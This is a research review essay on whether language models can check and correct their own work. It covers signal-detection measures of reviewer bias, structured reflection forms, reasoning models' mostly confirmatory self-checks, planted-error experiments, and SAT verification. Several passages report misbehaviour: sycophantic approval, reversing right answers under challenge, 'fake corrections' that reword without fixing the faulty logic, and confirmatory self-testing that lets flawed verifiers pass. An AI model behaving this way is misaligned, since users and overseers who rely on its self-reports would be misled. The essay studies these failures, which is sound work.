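A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have changed it. The request for an explanation and a fix was enough to make GPT-4o reject correct programs more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs also rose, but by less, from 26.2% to 36.0%.

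### Approval and doubt as one problem

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no judgements, separates two things that these results mix together. Let $H$ be the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects and $F$ the share of right answers that it rejects. With $z$ for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve,

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

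The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion $c$ measures how much it takes to make the reviewer object, so a reviewer with a low $c$ objects often. The checker described earlier, which approved 90% of right and wrong answers alike, has a $d'$ of zero and a high $c$. A reviewer that rejects 90% of both also has a $d'$ of zero, but its $c$ is low.

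For GPT-4o on HumanEval, Jin and Chen's counts give a criterion of −0.6 with the short prompt and −1.7 with the long one, while $d'$ falls from 2.6 to 2.1, after a standard correction for shares of 0% or 100%. The longer prompt made the model stricter but no better at telling correct code from incorrect code. In the experiment on AI-written text, *Represented but misread* also found that changing the stated share moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and $d'$ by only 0.14, with no consistent direction for $d'$. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for decisions to refuse unsafe requests. None of these experiments had a model review its own work, so applying the pattern to reflection prompts is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

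Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found both extremes in a single experiment. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then accepted or rejected the same solutions, and the solver revised each rejected solution once. The last two measures in the table are calculated from Tanveer's counts.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Accuracy after revision | $d'$ | $c$ |
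|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 41 | 18 | 58% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 52% | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Llama could solve almost none of the problems and approved 98 of the 100 solutions in fluent, hedged prose. The solver caught the most errors when it reviewed itself, but it also rejected 18 of its right answers, about a third. That did little harm only because it then kept 15 of those answers anyway and changed just three to wrong ones. The six-point gain from self-review wasn't statistically significant.

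The reviewers differed greatly in how readily they objected, so the request alone doesn't determine the verdict. The middle row may be misleading because Tanveer counted 16 unreadable reviews from gpt-oss-20b as approvals. Llama's $d'$ is based on only two rejections, so it means very little.

Low sensitivity would also explain why feedback on the same answer changes from one run to the next. In *Self-Contrast*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a model evaluate each of its GSM8K solutions several times, then read the feedback themselves. In 269 cases, the answer was wrong both before and after reflection. The model confidently marked the answer as needing no revision in 53.5% of these cases and gave inconsistent, mostly random feedback in 45.3%. It accurately and consistently identified the error in one case (0.4%).

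Of the 48 wrong answers that reflection corrected, 47.5% also had inconsistent feedback, so some of these successes were probably luck. In the same test, reflection made 52 right answers wrong, and nearly two thirds of those had inconsistent feedback too. When a model has little evidence either way, small differences in the prompt or in the random sampling of its words can decide what it writes. A model that writes "looks good" once may therefore give a different verdict on the same work another time.

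### Stricter forms

If free text allows vague approval, a form that requires the model to name a specific error might prevent it. Zhou (2026) tested this in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The model worked in a Reflexion loop with up to five attempts. After each failure, it wrote either a free-text reflection or a structured one with fields for the error type and a rule for the next attempt.

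Software enforced the structure by giving zero probability to every token that would break it. The model had to choose one of five error types: looking in the wrong passage, missing the link between two facts, inventing a fact, drawing a wrong inference, or giving a right answer in the wrong format.

Accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with the form. With the form, the model missed 23 questions it had solved with free text and solved 11 it had missed ($p = 0.059$). In the first round, the model diagnosed a formatting problem in 96 of 100 cases. On 58 questions, it repeated the same formatting error on every attempt. Zhou uses the term "structure snowballing" for this pattern, in which the model keeps adjusting the formatting of its answer without ever addressing its reasoning.

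The form didn't produce varied diagnoses, but the experiment is weak evidence that it made reflection worse. Zhou chose the 100 questions based on the free-text method's results, taking 55 that it solved after the first attempt and 45 that it never solved. Any other method, or even a second run of the same one, would probably fail some of the 55 and solve some of the 45. The model also received feedback after each attempt that it had failed, so the experiment didn't test intrinsic self-correction.

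Many of the formatting diagnoses may have been right. The scoring rejected "Three" where the expected answer was "three centuries". The structured reflection fixed this, while the free-text version explained the mismatch and then repeated "Three". In another example, the model was asked which of two bands has more members. It correctly answered Lawson on its second attempt, but the program marked this as a failure, apparently because it couldn't extract the answer. The next reflection wrongly attributed the failure to the model's reasoning and suggested that the other band was probably larger. The model answered Lawson again and passed. Zhou presents the case as a success for the deeper diagnosis, although the model passed by going against it.

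Executable tests are stricter still, but a model can choose ones that its work is bound to pass. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to judge whether other solutions were correct. Some of these programs contained conditions that the task didn't justify, such as a restriction on which files a solution could edit. In eight of the 16 cases examined, the agent had tested its program only on solutions that already met the unjustified conditions, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. The paper calls this practice confirmatory self-testing.

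### What training may contribute

Developers usually finish a model with preference training, in which people, or a model trained on their judgements, compare replies and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. This could produce boilerplate because raters like agreeable replies and familiar wording, so the model learns to favor a small stock of reassuring phrases and uses them when prompted for a review.

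The first step has some direct support. Saadat and Nemzer cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people and automated raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one, and that training on such preferences made models less truthful. The rest of the chain is conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same reflection prompts before and after preference training and comparing how often it approves sound and faulty work.

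Agreeableness might explain both failures, since a model that gives the answer the user seems to want would approve its work when given a checklist and back down when challenged. But it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 backed down more often after "Are you sure?" than after "You are wrong!", which makes it much clearer what the user wants to hear.

Overconfidence is another proposed effect of training, and it is easy to mismeasure. Saadat and Nemzer asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. They added the rating if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average, 69.0, which they read as good calibration. With 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, a model that said "100" every time would also average 69.0, so the score doesn't show that Gemini's confidence was related to whether it was right.

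One measured effect of training on the verdict comes from ordinary fine-tuning on examples, not from preference training. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples and Llama-3.1-8B on four. Each example showed a model keeping a right answer after being asked "Are you sure?" The table shows the share of yes-or-no answers each model changed. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracies.

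| | Right answers changed: before → after training | Wrong answers changed: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% → 0% | 29% → 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% → 0% | 52% → 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% → 0% | 68% → 2% |

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues present this as an easy fix for failed self-correction, but in Llama it mostly replaced one indiscriminate habit with another. Four examples, which can hardly have taught the model anything about the questions, were enough to move it from changing most of its answers, right or wrong, to keeping nearly all of them. GPT-4o did much better, since it stopped changing right answers to wrong ones and still corrected a quarter of its wrong answers.

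## Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models should be the most likely to avoid empty approval of their own work, because they review it without being asked and their training usually rewards right answers.

### Counting candidate answers

Kang and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Each model produced 3,427 rollouts (complete attempts at a problem): 32 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, four for each of 83 problems from the easier AMC competition, and one for each of the 1,175 problems in OlympiadBench and MATH500.

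A separate language model read each rollout line by line and marked every line that gave an answer, or a value one trivial step away from one. A program then compared these candidate answers with the correct one. Everything between one candidate and the next counted as a reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they reviewed.

Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Kang and colleagues report that the models used 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The average token counts in their appendix give 15% to 41% instead. The models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per rollout on MATH500 but 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025.

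Even a model that corrected every error could have a share of confirmatory reflections that high. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 first answers right and states five candidate answers in each rollout, so that each first answer is followed by four reflections, or 400 in total. If it corrected all 20 wrong answers in the first reflection and never changed a right one, 20 reflections would be corrective and 380, or 95%, would be confirmatory.

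### How many wrong answers the models repaired

A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that ended up right. Kang and colleagues don't report it, but their accuracies give a net version, in which each right answer lost cancels one repair:

$$\text{net repair share} = \frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{first accuracy}}{100\% - \text{first accuracy}}$$

The last three columns of the table are calculated this way.

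| | First → final accuracy, average of five sets | Net repair, average | Net repair, MATH500 | Net repair, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% → 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% → 64.4% | 8% | 38% | 2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% → 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% → 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 9% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% → 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% → 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 10% |
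| Magistral-Small | 82.0% → 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% → 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 3% |

On MATH500, reflection corrected between about a third and two thirds of the wrong first answers, so it often did more than approve them. On AIME 2025, it corrected at most a tenth.

But the MATH500 figures may be too high. If the marking model misread a right first answer, the program would have scored it as wrong and then counted the right final answer as a repair. About 6% of the marked candidates were faulty, and only 5% to 16% of first answers on MATH500 were wrong, so misreadings could account for much of the apparent repair. The AIME 2025 figures are less vulnerable to this error because many more answers were wrong.

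Kang and colleagues' method also leaves out every correction that a model makes before it first states an answer. *ReasoningFlow* counted these in three reasoning models and two ordinary ones. It found 19.1 checks on intermediate steps per chain of thought, and 6.1 checks of a final answer. When a model explicitly contradicted an earlier step, the replacement was correct 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. The replacements were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% against 5%).

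These local corrections therefore helped on balance, although the language model that graded the steps marked nearly two thirds of those overturned as correct. Some of those may have been valid inferences from a false premise. Many errors also needed no correction, since 79.6% of the reasoning models' faulty steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach.

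*Self-Verification Dilemma* distinguishes "rechecks", in which the model verifies a result it already has, from "rethinks", in which it changes its approach or restates the problem. Counting candidate answers doesn't separate the two. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflective steps, with larger shares on easier problems. The confirmation rate of 85% to 95% applies only to rechecks. Much of the useful work may well happen in rethinks.

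### What models learn from examples of reflection

Kang and colleagues also asked why training on long chains of thought improves models if most of the reflections in those chains change nothing. They collected solutions in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, then made six training sets by cutting the solutions off after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. They trimmed each set to 28 million tokens. The number of questions covered fell from 6,754 in the set with one candidate per solution to 3,405 in the set with six.

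Kang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. When Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, models trained on the six-candidate set were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the one-candidate set. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection only 0.3. They suggest that repeated reflection shows a model several routes to the same answer, which helps it solve new problems on the first try.

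The split was less extreme with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, where later reflection contributed 1.15 points of the 3.8-point total gain, or 30%. The training sets also gave the models little chance to learn to correct errors. Every solution ended in the right answer wherever it was cut, so the additional reflections must have been overwhelmingly confirmations of an answer that was already correct.

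A second experiment addressed this objection. For about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one solution that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of corrective solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. The share had no consistent effect on how often the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one, so seeing corrections was evidently not enough to teach these models to make them. The rate stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, and accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points.

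Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, had a similar effect in two models compared before and after training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Neither training procedure directly rewarded useful reflection, though some later methods do.

### Removing the checks

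Removing confirmatory reflection made Qwen3-8B less accurate. Kang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning at its first candidate answer. It used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so it made about a quarter more errors. On MATH500, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. When a small classifier allowed more reflection on problems that seemed likely to need it, the model used 24.5% fewer tokens than with full reasoning, and its accuracy was 81.8%.

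More selective methods did better. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for reflections that merely affirm earlier content, usually after a correct step. The first word of these reflections, often "Wait", tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When the researchers had the model generate again from the same point, it sometimes continued the solution instead of reflecting.

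One intervention set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever the model gave it a low probability, and left confident uses alone. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% with nearly the same accuracy. The model that sorted the reflections agreed with human labels only 80.6% of the time, but the intervention didn't depend on that model's labels at runtime.

Affirmation can be harmful, as one of their examples shows. A model has to arrange three maths books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. It calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is correct, but the 6 should be a 2, because two blocks of books can stand in only two orders. The answer should be 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, and checking the arithmetic can't reveal the mistake.

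*Self-Verification Dilemma* describes a method that uses past results to decide which rechecks to suppress. When a model starts a recheck, a program looks up similar rechecks from earlier problems. If those rarely found an error, the program inserts a short instruction to move on. It doesn't interrupt rethinks. The method cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

Stopping all reflection after the first answer noticeably hurt performance, while removing only hesitant or routine checks had very little effect. A model's hesitation before a check, or the record of similar checks, seems to help predict whether the check will be worthwhile.

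### Reflection on wrong answers

The most direct test looks only at wrong answers. In *EDGE-GRPO*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected several models' wrong answers to maths problems, added one of four phrases, such as "Wait!" or "Something is wrong here", and let the model continue. Most models then reached the right answer less than 5% of the time. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better but stayed below 10%.

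These rates are close to the 4% to 11% that Tsui found when small models saw their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message. The low rates show that prompting a model to doubt its answer rarely enables it to find the right one. The model's reflection wasn't necessarily superficial, though, because a wrong first answer often means that the problem is too hard for it.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues also found that, in most of the models, responses containing reflective phrases were much less accurate than average. They conclude that spontaneous reflection is often ineffective and may even cause errors. But the same difficulty applies here, because a model may write "check again" more often when it is struggling, which would produce this pattern too.

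In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a reasoning model finishes one solution and tries others. The title stands for "forest of errors", their term for mistakes that branch into further mistakes. Their figures imply that when the first solution was wrong, later solutions were right 5% to 8% of the time on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA. This is consistent with the low repair rates on AIME 2025 in the table above.

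They also warn that later solutions lead the model away from a right answer with a probability of up to 21.2%. They left out every case in which the first and later solutions were both right, so that figure overstates the chance of losing a right answer.

Even so, losses outnumbered repairs for all five models on both sets of problems. Kang and colleagues found the opposite for two of the same models on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-8B rose from 67.9% to 70.8% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 33.8% to 35.4%. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues compared the first solution with later ones, while Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate with the final answer. In the second comparison, a wrong second solution does not count as a loss if the model returns to its correct first one.

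The quality of reflection also declined in later solutions. Jiang and colleagues measured how often each solution contained reflection, whether the model followed through on it, and how deep an error it uncovered. In Qwen3-8B, these measures were 62.5%, 68.2% and 82.1% lower in the last solution than in the first.

They then inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its reasoning, and sorted its responses into three groups. In a true correction, the model found and fixed the error. In a refusal, it denied the error or left it in place. In a "fake correction", it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic.

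| When the prompt appeared | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

A fake correction is harder to spot than boilerplate approval because it looks like a real one. But the experiment doesn't establish that later solutions cause the problem. All the errors came from the first fifth of the reasoning, so a later prompt also referred to an error much further back, on which the model had since built more work.

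### Errors planted by researchers

Reasoning models seem much better at correcting errors when researchers plant them. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced a mistake, such as moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the original model continued from there with no prompt to reflect. The table shows accuracy for six of the seven models.

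| | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
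| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely. QwQ recovered well from mistakes in its own writing, but its GSM8K accuracy fell to 24.0% when a different model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that training linked QwQ's checking to its usual style. The larger ordinary models also corrected many errors, so the blind spot that Tsui measured is a matter of degree.

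Planted errors may be unusually easy to find. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the planted error changes this to 1.5. Llama identifies the mismatch, which it can do by rereading the question. A model's own mistake is less likely to contradict the question so plainly. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they planted may make recovery artificially simple.

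A model can also recover from an error without explicitly correcting it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in solutions that models had got right and let them continue. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. It explicitly corrected the error in 1.6% of cases and carried on as if the faulty step weren't there in the other 94.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a harder set of reasoning tasks, it reached a wrong answer 40.9% of the time. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed planted errors less often.

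The two experiments got very different results for Gemma on GSM8K. With a planted error, the 9B version was right about 96% of the time in Jia and Mu's test, while the larger 27B version was right 12.1% of the time in Silver and colleagues' test. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had already solved, but this can't explain much of the gap, since the 27B model normally solved 90.8%. The planted errors probably differed in how much they damaged the rest of the solution. A recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of error, so it's risky to treat it as a general measure of self-correction.

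Learning to correct planted errors doesn't readily teach models to correct their own either. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognize and fix artificial mistakes in simple tasks, but this didn't significantly improve their performance. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated it.

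### Reflection before reasoning training

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, traces reflection to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. The researchers tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on six sets of tasks. They gave each version faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," and recorded whether it reached the right answer. This reasoning was either planted or came from the model's own failed attempts.

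The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task set, and from at least one of its own errors in 154. Requiring only one success is a very lenient test, and any right answer counted as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake. The results are better evidence that the ability exists early than that it is reliable.

The researchers also compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". On a corrected version of GSM8K, accuracy with "Wait," closely followed

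$$a_{\text{wait}} = e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{none}}$$

where $e$ is the share of replies that explicitly pointed out an error, $a_{\text{told}}$ is the accuracy when the text admitted a mistake, and $a_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy with no added text when the model didn't mention one. When a model responded to "Wait," by objecting to the earlier reasoning, it did about as well as if the text had told it that the reasoning was wrong. When it didn't object, the word had no apparent benefit.

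More pre-training helped models point out their own errors more than it helped them fix those errors. On GSM8K, the logarithm of the amount of pre-training had a correlation of 0.75 with how often models explicitly reflected on their own errors. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.26, compared with 0.84 when the errors were planted. This is partly because the test of a model's own errors used only questions that every version of the same size had got wrong.

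*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found a similar gap in four ordinary models. It concludes that self-correction fails mainly because models don't detect errors as they write. But even when the experimenters had located the error, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so detecting more errors would still leave most uncorrected.

### Newer measurements

Later studies have measured how much reasoning continues after it stops being useful. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five reasoning models for a trial answer at each step. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after a trial answer first matched the final answer.

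Guan, Li and colleagues ran a more detailed test of six models on maths, science and programming in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (October 2026). They cut each chain of thought at many points, generated 16 answers from each point, and found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after that point. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged, but by the end accuracy was 9.03 points below its peak.

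The 64.3% fits the earlier findings, but the 9-point drop is probably inflated. With only 16 answers at each point, some measurements come out high by luck, and picking the highest favors those. If a model's true accuracy were 50% throughout, the best of 32 such measurements would average about 75%, so accuracy would seem to fall by about 25 points even though it hadn't changed. Luck matters less when a model is nearly always right, which may be why the drop was only 1.83 points on MATH500 but 16.98 on GPQA.

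Other work suggests that more checking can be a sign of trouble. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at logic problems that require satisfying a list of conditions. In the wrong attempts, models often started checking earlier and repeated similar operations more, yet finished sooner. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes cycles of reflection in which a small model repeats a derivation or contradicts its earlier progress. These are correlations, as with the reflective phrases in *EDGE-GRPO*, and being stuck could cause the extra checking.

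Long prompts may make models check their reasoning less, whether or not it needs checking. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers had a model continue nearly finished chains of thought with and without long added text in the prompt. With the added text, the model stopped reasoning in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without it, and used words such as "wait" less often. If this carries over to agents, whose prompts grow as they work, they may check their work less as more of it accumulates.

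Guan and colleagues studied six models, all open and all from 2025. Experiments that cut or alter a chain of thought need control over the model's text, and Silver and colleagues note that many closed frontier models don't allow this. *ReasoningFlow* found that reasoning models from three developers produced chains of thought with very similar structures, which is some reason to expect similar behavior in other systems. But this evidence is indirect, and the strongest current models could have much higher repair rates.

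## Which tasks gain from prompted reflection

A reflection prompt is most likely to work on its own when a model can check an answer much more easily than it can find one. Kamoi and colleagues proposed this condition in their 2024 survey, after finding no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. One exception in the survey is naming politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name as a separate, easier question. Another is a puzzle that asks for a way to make 24 from four given numbers, since finding a way can take many tries but checking one takes a line of arithmetic.

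Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, looked at the questions and first answers instead. They had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to a question, critique each one, and write a final answer based on the answers and critiques. A control version left out the critiques. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the critiques raised a score for similarity to good reference answers to 72.8, compared with 60.7 without them and 66.8 for a single answer. On HotpotQA, the critiques lowered accuracy to 76.2%, compared with 80.8% without them and 80.3% for a single answer.

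Reflection on HotpotQA tended to help when few of the first answers were right. In a follow-up with ten answers per question, some of them written from deliberately altered passages, reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the answers were right for easy questions and about 50% for hard ones. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because when more of the first answers are right, revision has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. But that doesn't explain why the threshold was higher for hard questions.

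The finding is hard to apply without knowing how many of the answers are right. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate its understanding of a question from −5 to 5, it typically chose 4 or 5, whether all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They suggest using disagreement among the answers instead.

### Satisfiability

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is an extreme case of a verifiable task. A small example is

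$$(x_1 \lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1 \lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)\land(x_1 \lor x_3)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Each bracket is a clause. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause contains at least one true part.

Suppose a model makes all three variables true. The third clause fails, because it needs $x_2$ or $x_3$ to be false. Checking this clause shows both that the answer is wrong and that any solution must change $x_2$ or $x_3$. Changing $x_3$ breaks the second clause, but changing $x_2$ satisfies all four.

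A model can check a proposed solution one clause at a time, but to find a solution it has to consider all the clauses together. A sample formula from Stav and colleagues has 40 clauses and 19 variables, which allow 524,288 possible assignments. A good search can skip most of these, but only by using connections between clauses. For example, $(\lnot x_8 \lor x_{19})$ and $(\lnot x_8 \lor \lnot x_{19})$, which are far apart in the list, together force $x_8$ to be false. A model that misses this and makes $x_8$ true will still find a broken clause if it checks all 40.

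### Five models on seven tests

Stav and colleagues gave five models 234 formulas that all had solutions. The first prompt asked for an assignment. The second told the model to act as a strict verifier, check each clause in turn, and either write "VERIFIED CORRECT" or explain the errors and give a corrected assignment. The model received no outside feedback.

They also tested the models on:

- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of 23 kinds of reasoning task, split into open and multiple-choice questions
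- multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge
- three word games: Wordle, Hangman and Codenames

For BBEH and HLE, the model wrote a separate critique before revising. The table shows scores before and after revision, and an asterisk marks gains that the researchers found significant. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro on SAT, BBEH and Codenames and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the rest, because Google withdrew the Gemini 3 Pro preview during the experiment.

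| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (%) | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open (%) | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
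| HLE (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle (0 to 100) | 1.8 → 0.3 | 30.7 → 36.5* | 3.9 → 6.0 | 8.8 → 27.5* | 42.3 → 43.7 |
| Hangman (0 to 100) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames (points) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and 19 of the gains were significant, though some only marginally. For example, Haiku's gain on the open BBEH questions comes from correcting roughly 47 wrong answers while changing about 32 right answers to wrong ones, a difference that wouldn't be significant in an ordinary two-sided test. The SAT gains are much larger and appear in every model.

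The next table breaks down the changes. In each cell, the first number is the share of all questions whose answers went from wrong to right, and the second is the share whose answers went from right to wrong.

| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 32.5% / 2.1% | 17.9% / 0% | 14.5% / 0.4% | 22.6% / 0.4% | 3.0% / 0% |
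| BBEH, open | 12.7% / 4.1% | 9.9% / 6.8% | 14.1% / 2.4% | 14.8% / 9.6% | 1.8% / 0.4% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 8.5% / 9.75% | 12.75% / 13.25% | 7.0% / 3.25% | 15.5% / 9.75% | 4.0% / 2.9% |
| HLE | 9.0% / 6.0% | 11.0% / 8.5% | 15.0% / 8.5% | 15.5% / 8.5% | 10.6% / 9.3% |

On Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, the models corrected between half and all of their wrong assignments. Mistral changed five correct assignments to wrong ones, and the other models changed at most one each. The phrase "VERIFIED CORRECT" is as formulaic as any boilerplate, but the model had to complete a check that could have found an error before writing it.

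Haiku's results show how much the balance between repairs and losses matters. On SAT, it started with 57 wrong assignments and 177 right ones. It repaired 42 of the wrong ones (73.7%) and spoiled none of the right ones, so by the net-effect formula

$$\Delta = 0.244 \times 0.737 - 0.756 \times 0 \approx +0.18$$

On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, it started with 260 wrong answers and 140 right ones. It repaired 51 (19.6%) and spoiled 53 (37.9%):

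$$\Delta = 0.65 \times 0.196 - 0.35 \times 0.379 \approx -0.005$$

Haiku corrected more errors on BBEH than on SAT, but its accuracy on BBEH fell because it also changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones.

The HLE gains look even less like correction. Haiku first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. Revision made 17 of those answers wrong and 22 of the 178 wrong answers right. The revised answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% of the time when it had been wrong, so revising was close to answering afresh. Haiku had so few right answers at the start that it could lose most of them and still gain overall.

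### Would a second attempt do as well?

Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with simply trying again. For SAT, a rough calculation is possible. If a model solves a share $p$ of the formulas on each of two independent attempts, and an infallible judge keeps a correct assignment whenever there is one, the final score is

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

| | First attempt | After review | Two attempts and an infallible judge |
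|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 85% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

The last column is optimistic, because a model that fails on a formula once is likely to fail on it again. The reviews still did about as well, which is a strong result, but it may come mostly from accurate checking followed by another try. There's little sign that the failed assignment itself helped the models find a better one, except perhaps for Mistral. A short program could also do the checking with very little computation.

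The first prompt may also have made the gains look larger. Stav and colleagues made sure the review prompt contained no new facts about the formula, but it did include an instruction to check each clause, which the first prompt lacked. A model told to check every clause before answering might have scored higher on its first attempt. That score would be the fairer baseline by Kamoi and colleagues' standard.

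Most tasks have no completely reliable way to check an answer. A common alternative to reflection is to sample several independent answers and take the most frequent one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven answers. In its tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and Reflexion both did worse than repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

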